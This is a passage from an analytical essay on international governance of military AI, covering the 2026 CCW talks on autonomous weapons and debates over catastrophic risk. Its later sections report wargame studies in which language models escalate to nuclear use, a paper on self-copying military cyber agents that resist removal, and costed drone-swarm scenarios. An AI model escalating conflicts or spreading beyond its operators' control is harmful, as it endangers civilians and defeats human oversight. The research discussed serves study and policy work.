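The European Union's AI Act also leaves out military systems, and its preamble describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its own treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. That treaty excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security.

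The declaration on frontier AI that 28 countries and the EU endorsed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, but does not mention armed forces. On the same day, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, announced in London that 31 countries had joined an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The US government therefore promoted both subjects on the same trip, but in unconnected documents.

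The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, grew out of the Bletchley summit. Its 2026 edition covers only general-purpose AI. It has chapters on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but none on how armies choose their targets. It discusses weapons mainly as something a malicious user might build with AI's help, the same emphasis that Khlaaf and colleagues criticized in American policy.

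### Military forums and their own gaps

The CCW's expert group does not cover the decision-support systems that armies used in Gaza and Iran. The General Assembly took up other military uses of AI in December 2024, when it adopted a resolution by the Netherlands and South Korea that led to António Guterres's 2025 report. The Assembly passes separate resolutions on autonomous weapons. In 2025, 156 states supported one that encouraged governments to "conduct further exchanges". Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, called the resolution extremely disappointing because it did not reflect most states' wish to start negotiating.

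The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have the widest scope, from logistics to nuclear command. The Netherlands hosted the first in February 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. Each produced a voluntary declaration. The United States and China both endorsed the first, but China did not endorse the second, and neither country endorsed the third, which only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed. The 2024 declaration asks states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. REAIM therefore addresses catastrophic risk, but only the risk that armies create by using AI.

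The UN Security Council has no such limits and can discuss anything that threatens international peace. On 24 November 2026 it debated conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change. The ICRC (2026) titled its president's speech with a warning against any technology that puts hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". Someone worried about superintelligence could have given almost the same warning.

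### Three proposals for a mandate

The best chance of a binding rule in 2026 was the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Until then the expert group had worked under a modest 2023 mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as reproduced by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the group's draft a good enough basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In a joint appeal in August, quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, the UN and the ICRC argued that autonomous weapons are "not part of a distant future" and that the conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules.

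The group's 4 September agreement was weaker than many of those states wanted. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report based on the UN documents, summarizes the result. The group agreed that states should operate autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the kinds of target and the time and area of use, and be able to stop the weapons where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and automation bias. The ICRC objected that the group had restated general principles without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict. The negotiators left out a widely supported ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. Of the humanitarian side's proposals, that ban is the closest to what people who fear loss of control are asking for.

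Governments disagreed about what to do next. The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that a non-binding document would be best, because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year, and thought states should settle the remaining disputes in the negotiations rather than debate them again beforehand. Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee responsible, had proposed a protocol by 2028. Løvold's newsletter belongs to the foundation Lex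 International and is openly pro-treaty.

| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meeting days in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 50 (10 a year) |
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 30 (15 a year) |
| Adopted on 21 November | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 20 (10 a year) |

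The adopted mandate combines the deadline proposed by the treaty's supporters with the ten days of talks a year proposed by the Americans, so it allows less total time than any of the proposals.

On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution that called on the CCW's parties to advance to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. However, the resolution called only for "an instrument", which a state can support without wanting to be bound. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and only about a dozen opposed. Halfway through the conference, the campaign recorded 98 states that supported a binding instrument or, as Jurist puts it, were open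 to negotiating one. Support for a treaty is broad by any of these counts, but it shrinks as the question becomes more specific.

### The week in Geneva

Løvold (2026) also gives the fullest account of the conference, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention was working, which is the purpose of a review conference. They still discussed the mandate. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

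By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon, a new text included a proposal for a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states add protocols.

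The talks ran into the night, and the states that wanted a treaty gradually gave way. The framework protocol became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then the same instrument with no presumption that it would be one. At about two in the morning, the draft on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

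Russia's reasons were partly legal and partly procedural. According to Jurist, the Russian delegation argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous technology, and pointed to an earlier paper in which Russia had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. Løvold reports a rumour that the head of the delegation claimed to have no instructions to accept any negotiations. Delegates suspected that this was a tactic, though the claim could have been true.

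Under the new mandate, the expert group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. It will write a document explaining which principles of humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how to implement them, and will consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its report in 2028 is supposed to recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Since the group also works by consensus, either the United States or Russia can block that recommendation.

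The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this "a significant step forward", with some justification, because the previous mandate was to collect elements for a document and this one is to write it. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC also cited evidence that AI can act outside the control of its developers and users, the central worry about advanced AI, as a reason to ban unpredictable weapons quickly by treaty.

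Stop Killer Robots and the Future of Life Institute, which is better known for its warnings about superintelligence, both criticized the outcome. Max Tegmark, speaking for the institute, called it an "empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said that delay puts "civilians and humanity at risk". In October the institute had published a survey in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. A survey takes money and staff, so at least one prominent group devoted to long-term risk was still working for the treaty before the outcome, in addition to criticizing it afterward.

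### Washington and Beijing

Two presidents can discuss weapons and superintelligence in the same conversation because they are not bound by a forum's mandate. American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026, as Kritski and Almeida note in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (2026). After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

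Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, and that China said the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement.

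Two years earlier, the White House had put a narrower promise in writing. In its account of Joe Biden's meeting with Xi in Lima in November 2024, it said both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would go much further, since it would also cover an air strike on a single house. But it is hard to hold anyone to a spoken remark by one side's minister, and the word "involved" covers even an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds.

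Kritski, a doctoral student in philosophy, and Almeida, a computer scientist, argue that fear of an extreme outcome often leads to rules. They cite nuclear arms control and the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, and hope that fear of military AI beyond human control will also lead to rules. Their concern is what people might do with advanced AI, and they dismiss as fantasy the idea that machines might decide to exterminate humanity.

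The American and Chinese talks partly support their argument. If faulty software started a nuclear war, both countries would suffer, so each has a selfish reason to promise human control over nuclear weapons. Neither has the same reason to protect civilians in a third country from its own targeting software. Shared fear therefore seems more likely to produce rules about nuclear command than about distinction or proportionality.

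### Where the separation came from

One explanation for the separate forums is that people worried about catastrophe set the civilian agenda and had little interest in targeting. Another is that governments kept defence out of civilian forums so that nobody could restrict their armed forces. If long-term concern were responsible, the exclusions should date from 2023 or later, when that concern became prominent in politics. Several are older:

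- The Council of Europe's founding statute, from 1949, puts national defence outside the whole organization's scope. Its AI treaty could hardly have done otherwise.
- The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act already exempted military systems in April 2021, more than a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. The rules on the most powerful general-purpose models came later.
- The CCW's parties began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, so military AI had a forum of its own nine years before the Bletchley summit.

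People who fear superintelligence don't seem to have set the limits of the more recent UN panel either. The General Assembly set them six months before it appointed Bengio and the other members. The American resolution of 2024, which had the same limit, was mainly about using AI for sustainable development. The panel's suggested topics include open-source software and AI's effects on culture and language, which are unlikely priorities for anyone preoccupied with extinction.

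Bletchley is the exception, because long-term concern clearly influenced its organizers' choice of frontier AI as the subject. The later summits provide a rough test of whether that concern kept military AI out. When France widened the agenda in February 2025, about two dozen countries signed a separate declaration on military AI and human control of weapons. If fear of advanced AI had been the only obstacle, one would expect more than this once that fear no longer dominated the agenda.

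A government may gain freedom of action from an old exclusion for military systems without having wanted it. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belong to the EU, whose AI Act exempts military systems, and all three then campaigned for a binding protocol in Geneva. They evidently want rules for autonomous weapons and think a weapons convention is the right place for them. This division of labour is reasonable because regulators of hiring software lack arms control diplomats' knowledge of how missile defence systems work.

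The United States, by contrast, proposed the General Assembly's civilian resolution, which is limited to non-military AI, and also opposed binding rules in the forum for weapons. A wish to leave weapons to specialists would not explain this opposition. In a working paper, the United States justified it by citing the flexibility of voluntary rules and the benefits of autonomy for civilians, and US officials may well believe this. Still, the result is that American forces stay free of any binding international rule written specifically for AI. The wish for freedom of action explains Russian and American policy well, but it poorly explains the policies of the states that sought a treaty.

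The desire for consensus probably also contributed to the separation. The General Assembly created the scientific panel without a vote, and agreement is much easier if the text leaves out military AI, the subject most likely to draw an objection.

### Whether more attention would have produced a treaty

Distraction by advanced AI does not seem to explain why there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, because support for a treaty grew while advanced AI dominated the news. The number of states ready to negotiate on the expert group's draft rose from 42 to more than 70 in a year when fear of advanced AI was widespread. In the disarmament committee, the 2026 resolution won seven more votes than the 2025 one, even though its demands were greater.

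The 2026 schedule doesn't suggest that delegations were too busy to attend both forums either. The weapons talks ran for fifteen days in Geneva, in March, late summer and November. The UN's civilian dialogue on AI was scheduled for two days in the same city in July. A small mission could have attended both, though it might have had less time to prepare.

The best evidence of neglect is the 2025 annual meeting of the CCW's parties, which lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. The delegates skipped the general debate. But the president had accepted the job on the understanding that the meeting would be short, and the delegates still scheduled all fifteen days of talks for 2026.

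The consensus rule explains much more. At least 98 states were willing to negotiate a binding instrument or open to doing so, but two determined opponents were enough to prevent a mandate. Løvold notes that the CCW has not adopted a protocol since 2003.

But the consensus rule only matters when a state is determined to use it to block agreement. In 1995 the same convention adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people, before anyone had used them in war. Armies valued those lasers less than they value autonomous drones. At the REAIM summits, no country can stop the others from signing, yet the United States and China stayed out in 2026. Majority voting in Geneva would have produced a mandate, but it would not have made either power accept the resulting rules.

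It is a little odd that the United States and Russia fought so hard, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers. Both governments could have let the others negotiate a text and then declined to join it. Presumably they expected that people would judge them by the protocol's standard even if they did not join, or that it would make allies reluctant to buy and host certain weapons.

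The majority can also avoid the veto by negotiating outside the CCW. Canada led governments in doing this for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, and Norway did the same for the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty. States that want a ban on some autonomous weapons could take this route now, and Løvold thinks they will have to. So the consensus rule explains why the CCW has no protocol on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't fully explain why there is no treaty.

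Part of the reason is that many governments want the great powers to join any agreement. In 2024 Japan told the UN that all relevant countries should take part, including those with advanced technology, and that it preferred effective rules to legally binding ones. A treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan's weapons but not those of these neighbours. Austria might reply that a strict treaty can change the behaviour of countries that have not joined it, whereas a vague text that everybody accepts changes very little.

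Lack of attention could still matter here. Moving a negotiation outside the UN requires a government willing to pay for conferences and annoy its allies, and a public that rewards it for doing so. In the 1990s, photographs of children who had lost legs to mines helped create that public support. Nobody has shown that fear of superintelligence has displaced public interest in autonomous weapons, and the 94% figure in the Future of Life Institute's British survey suggests that it hasn't. But answering yes to a pollster takes little commitment, and by early December 2026 no government had offered to lead such a negotiation, as Canada and Norway once did.

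## The opposite argument, that humanitarian law takes effort from catastrophic risks

Some people who fear a global catastrophe regard the campaign against autonomous weapons as a distraction. According to Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, viewers who thought the real danger was AI that improves itself without limit made this complaint about the film *Slaughterbots*. Bogosian's 2017 *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* urged effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time, to put no effort into stopping such weapons.

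A milder version accepts that military AI is dangerous but holds that humanitarian lawyers watch for the wrong danger. They ask whether each attack spares civilians, and pay little attention to whether AI could turn a border clash into a nuclear war. The argument copies the distraction argument premise by premise:

1. Attention, money and diplomatic time are limited.
2. Work on humanitarian law takes a share of them that would otherwise go to preventing escalation and nuclear war.
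3. A catastrophe is more likely as a result.
4. Humanitarian law prevents fewer deaths than this added risk causes in expectation.

Premise 2 needs the same kind of evidence as its counterpart, and there is hardly any. If Stop Killer Robots closed tomorrow, its staff would probably move to other humanitarian campaigns rather than to research on early-warning radar. The two causes are unlikely to compete for money, since private funders already give far more to AI safety than the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme ever cost. Again, they are more likely to compete for diplomats' time in small missions, where the same person may handle both autonomous weapons and nuclear questions.

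### Ruhl's advice to donors

In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, Ruhl (2022) made this argument to philanthropists on behalf of Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Founders Pledge's summary, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, gives three reasons why the problem was neglected despite the publicity. First, the largest organizations worked mostly on humanitarian issues. Second, the few researchers who studied other dangers had even less money, and there were too few qualified people. Third, the most popular remedy, a treaty banning "killer robots", was not the most likely to succeed.

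Ruhl thought that strategic dangers, those that affect the chance of a war between great powers, were neglected. Autonomous weapons speed up decisions, officers may trust a machine's wrong assessment of an enemy, and complicated systems have more ways to cause an accident that the other side mistakes for an attack. Military competition over AI could also make the later development of AGI less safe. Ruhl advised donors to fund research on these dangers and confidence-building measures, which are steps short of a treaty that rivals take to reassure each other, such as setting up a hotline or giving advance notice of a test. He also advised them to focus on the states most likely to build and use the weapons, possibly starting with talks between two of them, instead of trying to include every state.

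This claim is about neglect and is weaker than premise 2. Strategic dangers could be underfunded even if humanitarian groups had never taken any money from work on them.

Events since 2022 support his pessimism about the treaty, because the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate one. The alternative he preferred has a mixed record. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a government can drop a statement more easily than leave a treaty. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, finds that confidence-building measures for military AI remain underdeveloped and that states still lack a common way to assess its risks.

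Ruhl's description of the humanitarian organizations is now partly out of date. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI asked for views "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems" (quoted in Acheson 2025, a submission for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom). Stop Killer Robots, the best-known campaign, has widened its work from autonomous weapons to the use of AI in applying force generally. This brings it closer to Ruhl's subject, but it hasn't adopted his priorities, since its stated reasons are still harm to civilians and damage to services such as healthcare.

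Researchers who study catastrophic risks also neglected military AI. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) found that their own field had concentrated on future, very capable AI and, with few exceptions, had paid little attention to how armies might cause a catastrophe with the AI they already have. Since few of these researchers were working on the problem, humanitarian law can hardly have drawn much of their effort away from it.

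### Aguirre's arithmetic

Fear of escalation can also lead someone to support a treaty. Aguirre (2020) wrote *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* for the Future of Life Institute to persuade effective altruists who doubted that the issue mattered. Aguirre hopes that governing these weapons would be practice for governing AGI, and also makes two arguments about mass death.

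One is a reply to people who welcome autonomous weapons because they spare soldiers. Suppose that a war between human armies kills n soldiers and has a probability p of growing into a nuclear war that kills N people. The expected number of deaths is n + pN. If machines do the fighting, no soldiers die in the conventional war, but the probability of a nuclear war changes to p′, and the expected number of deaths is p′N. Machines therefore save lives on balance only if

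p′N < n + pN, or, rearranged, p′ − p < n/N.

With 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war that kills a billion people, the limit is 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points. If the human war had a 1% chance of going nuclear, the machine war would have to stay below 1.005%. (The post gives the difference in deaths as (p′ − p)(N − n), which would rule out any rise at all. It should be (p′ − p)N − n, but the slip hardly matters when N is so much larger than n.)

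The limit depends heavily on how bad the nuclear war would be:

| Soldiers spared (n) | Deaths in a nuclear war (N) | Largest acceptable rise in its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 7 billion | 0.0007 percentage points |
| 50,000 | 1 billion | 0.005 percentage points |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.5 percentage points |
| 500,000 | 10 million | 5 percentage points |

Only n is based on much experience. For N, Aguirre assumes one to seven billion deaths in the first year of a large nuclear war, but a war that stopped after a few explosions would kill far fewer. Aguirre cites estimates from 0.5% to 20% for the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades. The rise from p to p′ decides the result of the comparison, and its size is a pure guess.

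Even its direction is disputed. Aguirre expects a rise, because weapons that fight other weapons have to be fast and hard to predict, so they may react to each other before anyone can step in. A critic who commented on the post thought incidents would be less likely to escalate if fewer people died at the start. This is also plausible, because a government that loses a drone has no pilot's death to avenge. The critic also estimated that if automation prevented a quarter of the 87,000 deaths a year in wars involving states, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades.

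Aguirre gives the example of a nuclear risk that rises by a tenth. At the low end, if the risk rises from 0.5% to 0.55% and a billion people would die, the increase adds 500,000 expected deaths, which is fewer than the number of lives the critic's machines would save. At the high end, if it rises from 20% to 22% and seven billion would die, the increase adds 140 million. The same formula can therefore support either side, depending on the guesses used.

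Wars could also become more frequent. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) argues that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start an offensive war. If each war had a 0.1% chance of killing a billion people, that would be a million expected deaths per war. Even if that chance stayed the same, 5% more wars would cancel the benefit of sparing 50,000 soldiers in each.

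The formula leaves out civilians in the conventional war, the people humanitarian law exists to protect. If strict compliance saved 20,000 of them, a reduction of 0.002 percentage points in the chance of a billion deaths would save as many people in expectation. The opposite argument relies on this comparison, because someone who accepts these numbers will prefer even a slightly larger reduction in nuclear risk to strict compliance.

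### Cheap swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Aguirre also argues that some autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe directly. The post defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill a great many people with very little support. Killing that many with rifles or tanks takes an army. Small drones that each carry an explosive charge and find their own victims would meet this definition. Aguirre guesses that a factory could make them for $100 each. If half of them fail and delivery doubles the cost, each death would cost $400, and killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. The drones might fit in one shipping container. They could also select victims by face or ethnic group, which Aguirre thinks would make people more willing to use them.

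Humanitarian law already clearly forbids such an attack, but anyone planning one would not be trying to comply. Better weapon reviews and better-trained operators would therefore not help prevent it, though limits on who can make and sell the drones might.

The critic on Aguirre's post doubted that the attack would work, arguing that drones at that price fly only about 100 metres, most people are indoors at any given time, and the first explosions would warn everyone else. The critic also thought that producing hundreds of thousands of armed drones would be an industrial project beyond any terrorist group.

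Maas and colleagues ask whether drone swarms could cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths in several regions within a few years. Killing a million people would take two million drones, which would cost $400 million at Aguirre's prices. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million and a North Korean warhead between $18 million and $53 million, so they conclude that swarms would probably be somewhat less cost-effective than nuclear weapons. They also doubt that anyone could get enough drones. A 2019 forecast was that armed forces would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade, though shops sold around five million consumer drones in 2020.

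The war in Ukraine has since made that forecast look far too low, so the supply argument is weaker than it was in 2023. Delivery is still a serious obstacle. Maas and colleagues thought swarms might one day kill as many people as the Hiroshima bomb did, but were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future. Turchin is also sceptical, and lists four conditions for swarms to become a global catastrophic risk: AGI arrives late, drones cost less than a dollar each, defences lag behind, and armies around the world adopt swarms as a strategic weapon that can kill civilians.

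Maas and colleagues are more worried about AI in and around nuclear forces. Nuclear weapons that could kill millions already exist, so software would only have to contribute to a bad decision about them to cause a catastrophe. Garcia describes several ways this could happen. AI in an early-warning system could raise a false alarm, or hackers could exploit software in the command system. A government might also begin to doubt that its missiles would survive a first strike, and so feel pressure to fire early.

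Garcia attributes these dangers and violations of humanitarian law to the same cause. Systems trained on data can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data, whether they are distinguishing civilians from fighters or missiles from clouds.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers can't observe AI in real nuclear crises, so they test language models in invented ones. In an influential experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five models each ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, and all five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Newer experiments use better models, and their results depend heavily on how the experiment is designed.

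The most dramatic of them, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the affected player that this was an accident.

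| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. In two of them, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and an accident then escalated it to the highest level. In the third, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war on the fourth turn.

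The models never used any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Threats usually failed, with opponents backing down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. Deadlines mattered a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

In one episode, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes near a deadline and described them as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". An accident then turned the campaign into all-out war. The model had correctly used the language of distinction, a principle of humanitarian law, but this did not make the escalation less dangerous.

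Jensen and colleagues used a simpler design and found much more restraint. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model advised and how the question was framed. Eight models answered each of 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose to threaten nuclear force much more often, from 8% to 22% of the time depending on the model.

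The answers were also unstable. All five runs matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Across all models, nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. According to Jensen and colleagues, another experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

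Game length explains part of the gap between the two main experiments. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, and a model with a 1% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in about 15% of such games, far below the 64% to 86% that Payne found. The rest of the gap probably comes from opponents who retaliated and from the requirement that one side win. Jensen and colleagues offered no options such as consulting allies or asking for more information, and had no human answers for comparison.

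Simple instructions can make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral-7B, running each variant ten times. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and ended its nuclear strikes, which were already rare. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But the simulated countries still escalated over the 14 days, though less than before. A staff officer who wants bold options can also leave the instruction out.

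All the models in these experiments are several releases old, and none of the experiments shows that any army lets a language model advise on nuclear strikes. But the experiments do support Ruhl on one point. Tests of models on the law of war mostly count unlawful targets and disproportionate strikes, so a model could do well on them while recommending a nuclear threat in one crisis out of five.

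### Cyber agents that both camps overlook

Dubber and Lazar's *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) identifies a neglected danger, military software that plans and carries out cyberattacks on its own. According to the paper, AI safety researchers miss this danger because they concentrate on a future superintelligence and give only vague accounts of how it would do harm, and military ethicists miss it because they concentrate on physical weapons. Aguirre's post is an example of this neglect, since it sets cyberweapons aside at the start as a separate issue.

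A robot that escapes its operators' control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. Dubber and Lazar compare this to an industrial accident. A software agent has no such limit. It could copy itself to computers around the world and keep spare copies of its parts, so it could survive the loss of any one machine, and defenders might never be sure they had removed it. States would probably build such agents to threaten power, fuel and water supplies, because those threats are useful for coercion. A weak state might also want one that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership. States racing to build these agents first might release one before testing it properly.

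As of 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. AI tools could already help with almost every stage of an attack, but no system could reliably direct a whole operation by itself. Dubber and Lazar treat building such an agent as an engineering problem, far easier than building a superintelligence. In 2026, Anthropic's models got into real computer systems during tests, which makes their view more plausible, though those models did not spread.

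The paper answers three objections. To the objection that AI agents are too unreliable, it replies that computer networks are more orderly than battlefields, and that two much cruder programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. To the objection that defenders would notice such large programs moving, it replies that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from big companies unnoticed. It also argues that a ban probably would not work, because states could not check compliance and might relax their defences. It recommends instead keeping the software away from proxies and criminals, developing AI that detects and disables such agents, and making sure that people can run waterworks and power grids by hand.

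Humanitarian law is more useful here than the paper suggests. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, and an agent that spreads by itself through civilian networks looks like a clear example. Weapon reviewers who do their job properly ought to reject it. They might therefore be among the people who could prevent this catastrophe, but many armies have too few of them.

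### Lawful killing on a vast scale

In *Handle With Care*, a paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, Eggert (2022) argues that even perfect compliance with humanitarian law is compatible with "morally wrongful killing on a massive scale". The law gives both sides the same permissions, whatever they are fighting for. A Russian soldier in Ukraine may lawfully kill civilians as a side effect of an attack if their deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. Eggert finds this morally absurd because no number of innocent deaths is proportionate to an unjust goal. The law also lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing to lose their right to life.

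The proportionality rule applies to each attack separately and doesn't limit total civilian deaths. An army that made 10,000 lawful strikes, each killing three civilians, would kill 30,000 civilians without breaking the rule. Software that finds targets faster makes such totals easier to reach.

Eggert thinks there are good reasons to permit this when people do the fighting. Soldiers often cannot tell whether their cause is just, some fight under duress or because their government lied to them, and it would be unfair to forbid them to defend themselves. These reasons don't apply to a machine, which has no life to defend and cannot be an innocent victim of propaganda. Eggert therefore wants stricter rules for autonomous weapons, based on individual human rights. Such rules could let them attack only objects, or use only non-lethal force against people.

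One could reply that a person still decides to use the weapon, and may be as deceived or frightened as any other soldier. Eggert answers that an excuse for the person does not justify killing by the machine. This answer is more convincing for an officer in a distant command centre, who has time to think and is in no danger, than for a soldier who switches on an autonomous gun to stop an assault.

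Eggert's argument supports one half of the opposite argument, the claim that obeying the laws of war is too low a standard. It doesn't support the other half, because someone who believes each person has a right not to be killed will not accept a civilian's death in exchange for a slightly smaller chance of nuclear war.

### Duty against expected value

The simplest reply to the opposite argument is that humanitarian law is binding. An army that bombs a school without checking recent images breaks the law, even if it spent the money it saved on a crisis hotline with Beijing. Most people also think killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death, so a government can't make up for killing civilians by slightly lowering the risk of another war.

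This reply applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The duty to take feasible precautions does not set the number of analysts an army must employ, and no rule obliges a state to seek a new treaty. A foreign ministry with one diplomat to spare is free to send that person to talks on nuclear command and leave the CCW to others. Donors and researchers have even more freedom. A foundation that funds work on nuclear early warning does not wrong anyone in Gaza or Minab, though its choice may still be a poor one.

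The duty to follow humanitarian law is hardest to defend in an emergency. If only an unlawful strike could stop a launch that would kill millions, many people would excuse the strike. But governments rarely face that choice. They usually decide how to divide a budget, and a government that can afford autonomous weapons can also afford to review them and to talk to its rivals.

Another reply is that the arithmetic proves too much. As N grows, n/N shrinks towards zero. If N includes everyone who would never be born after human extinction, it can be made almost arbitrarily large, and then no number of present victims could justify even the smallest rise in the risk. Price answered that the probabilities claimed for AI are not tiny. The estimates for nuclear war are not tiny either, but a single weapon, grant or treaty may well have only a tiny effect on them, which nobody could measure. Telling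 a 1% chance of escalation from a 1.005% chance would require observing about 60 million wars of each kind.

So a claim about such small changes has to rest on an understanding of what causes them. A nuclear force that can launch without human approval is clearly dangerous, even without statistics, and the expected-value argument is a good reason to work on preventing one. But it doesn't justify cutting weapon reviews, because nobody has described how fewer reviews would make nuclear war less likely.

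### Whether a treaty is a lost cause

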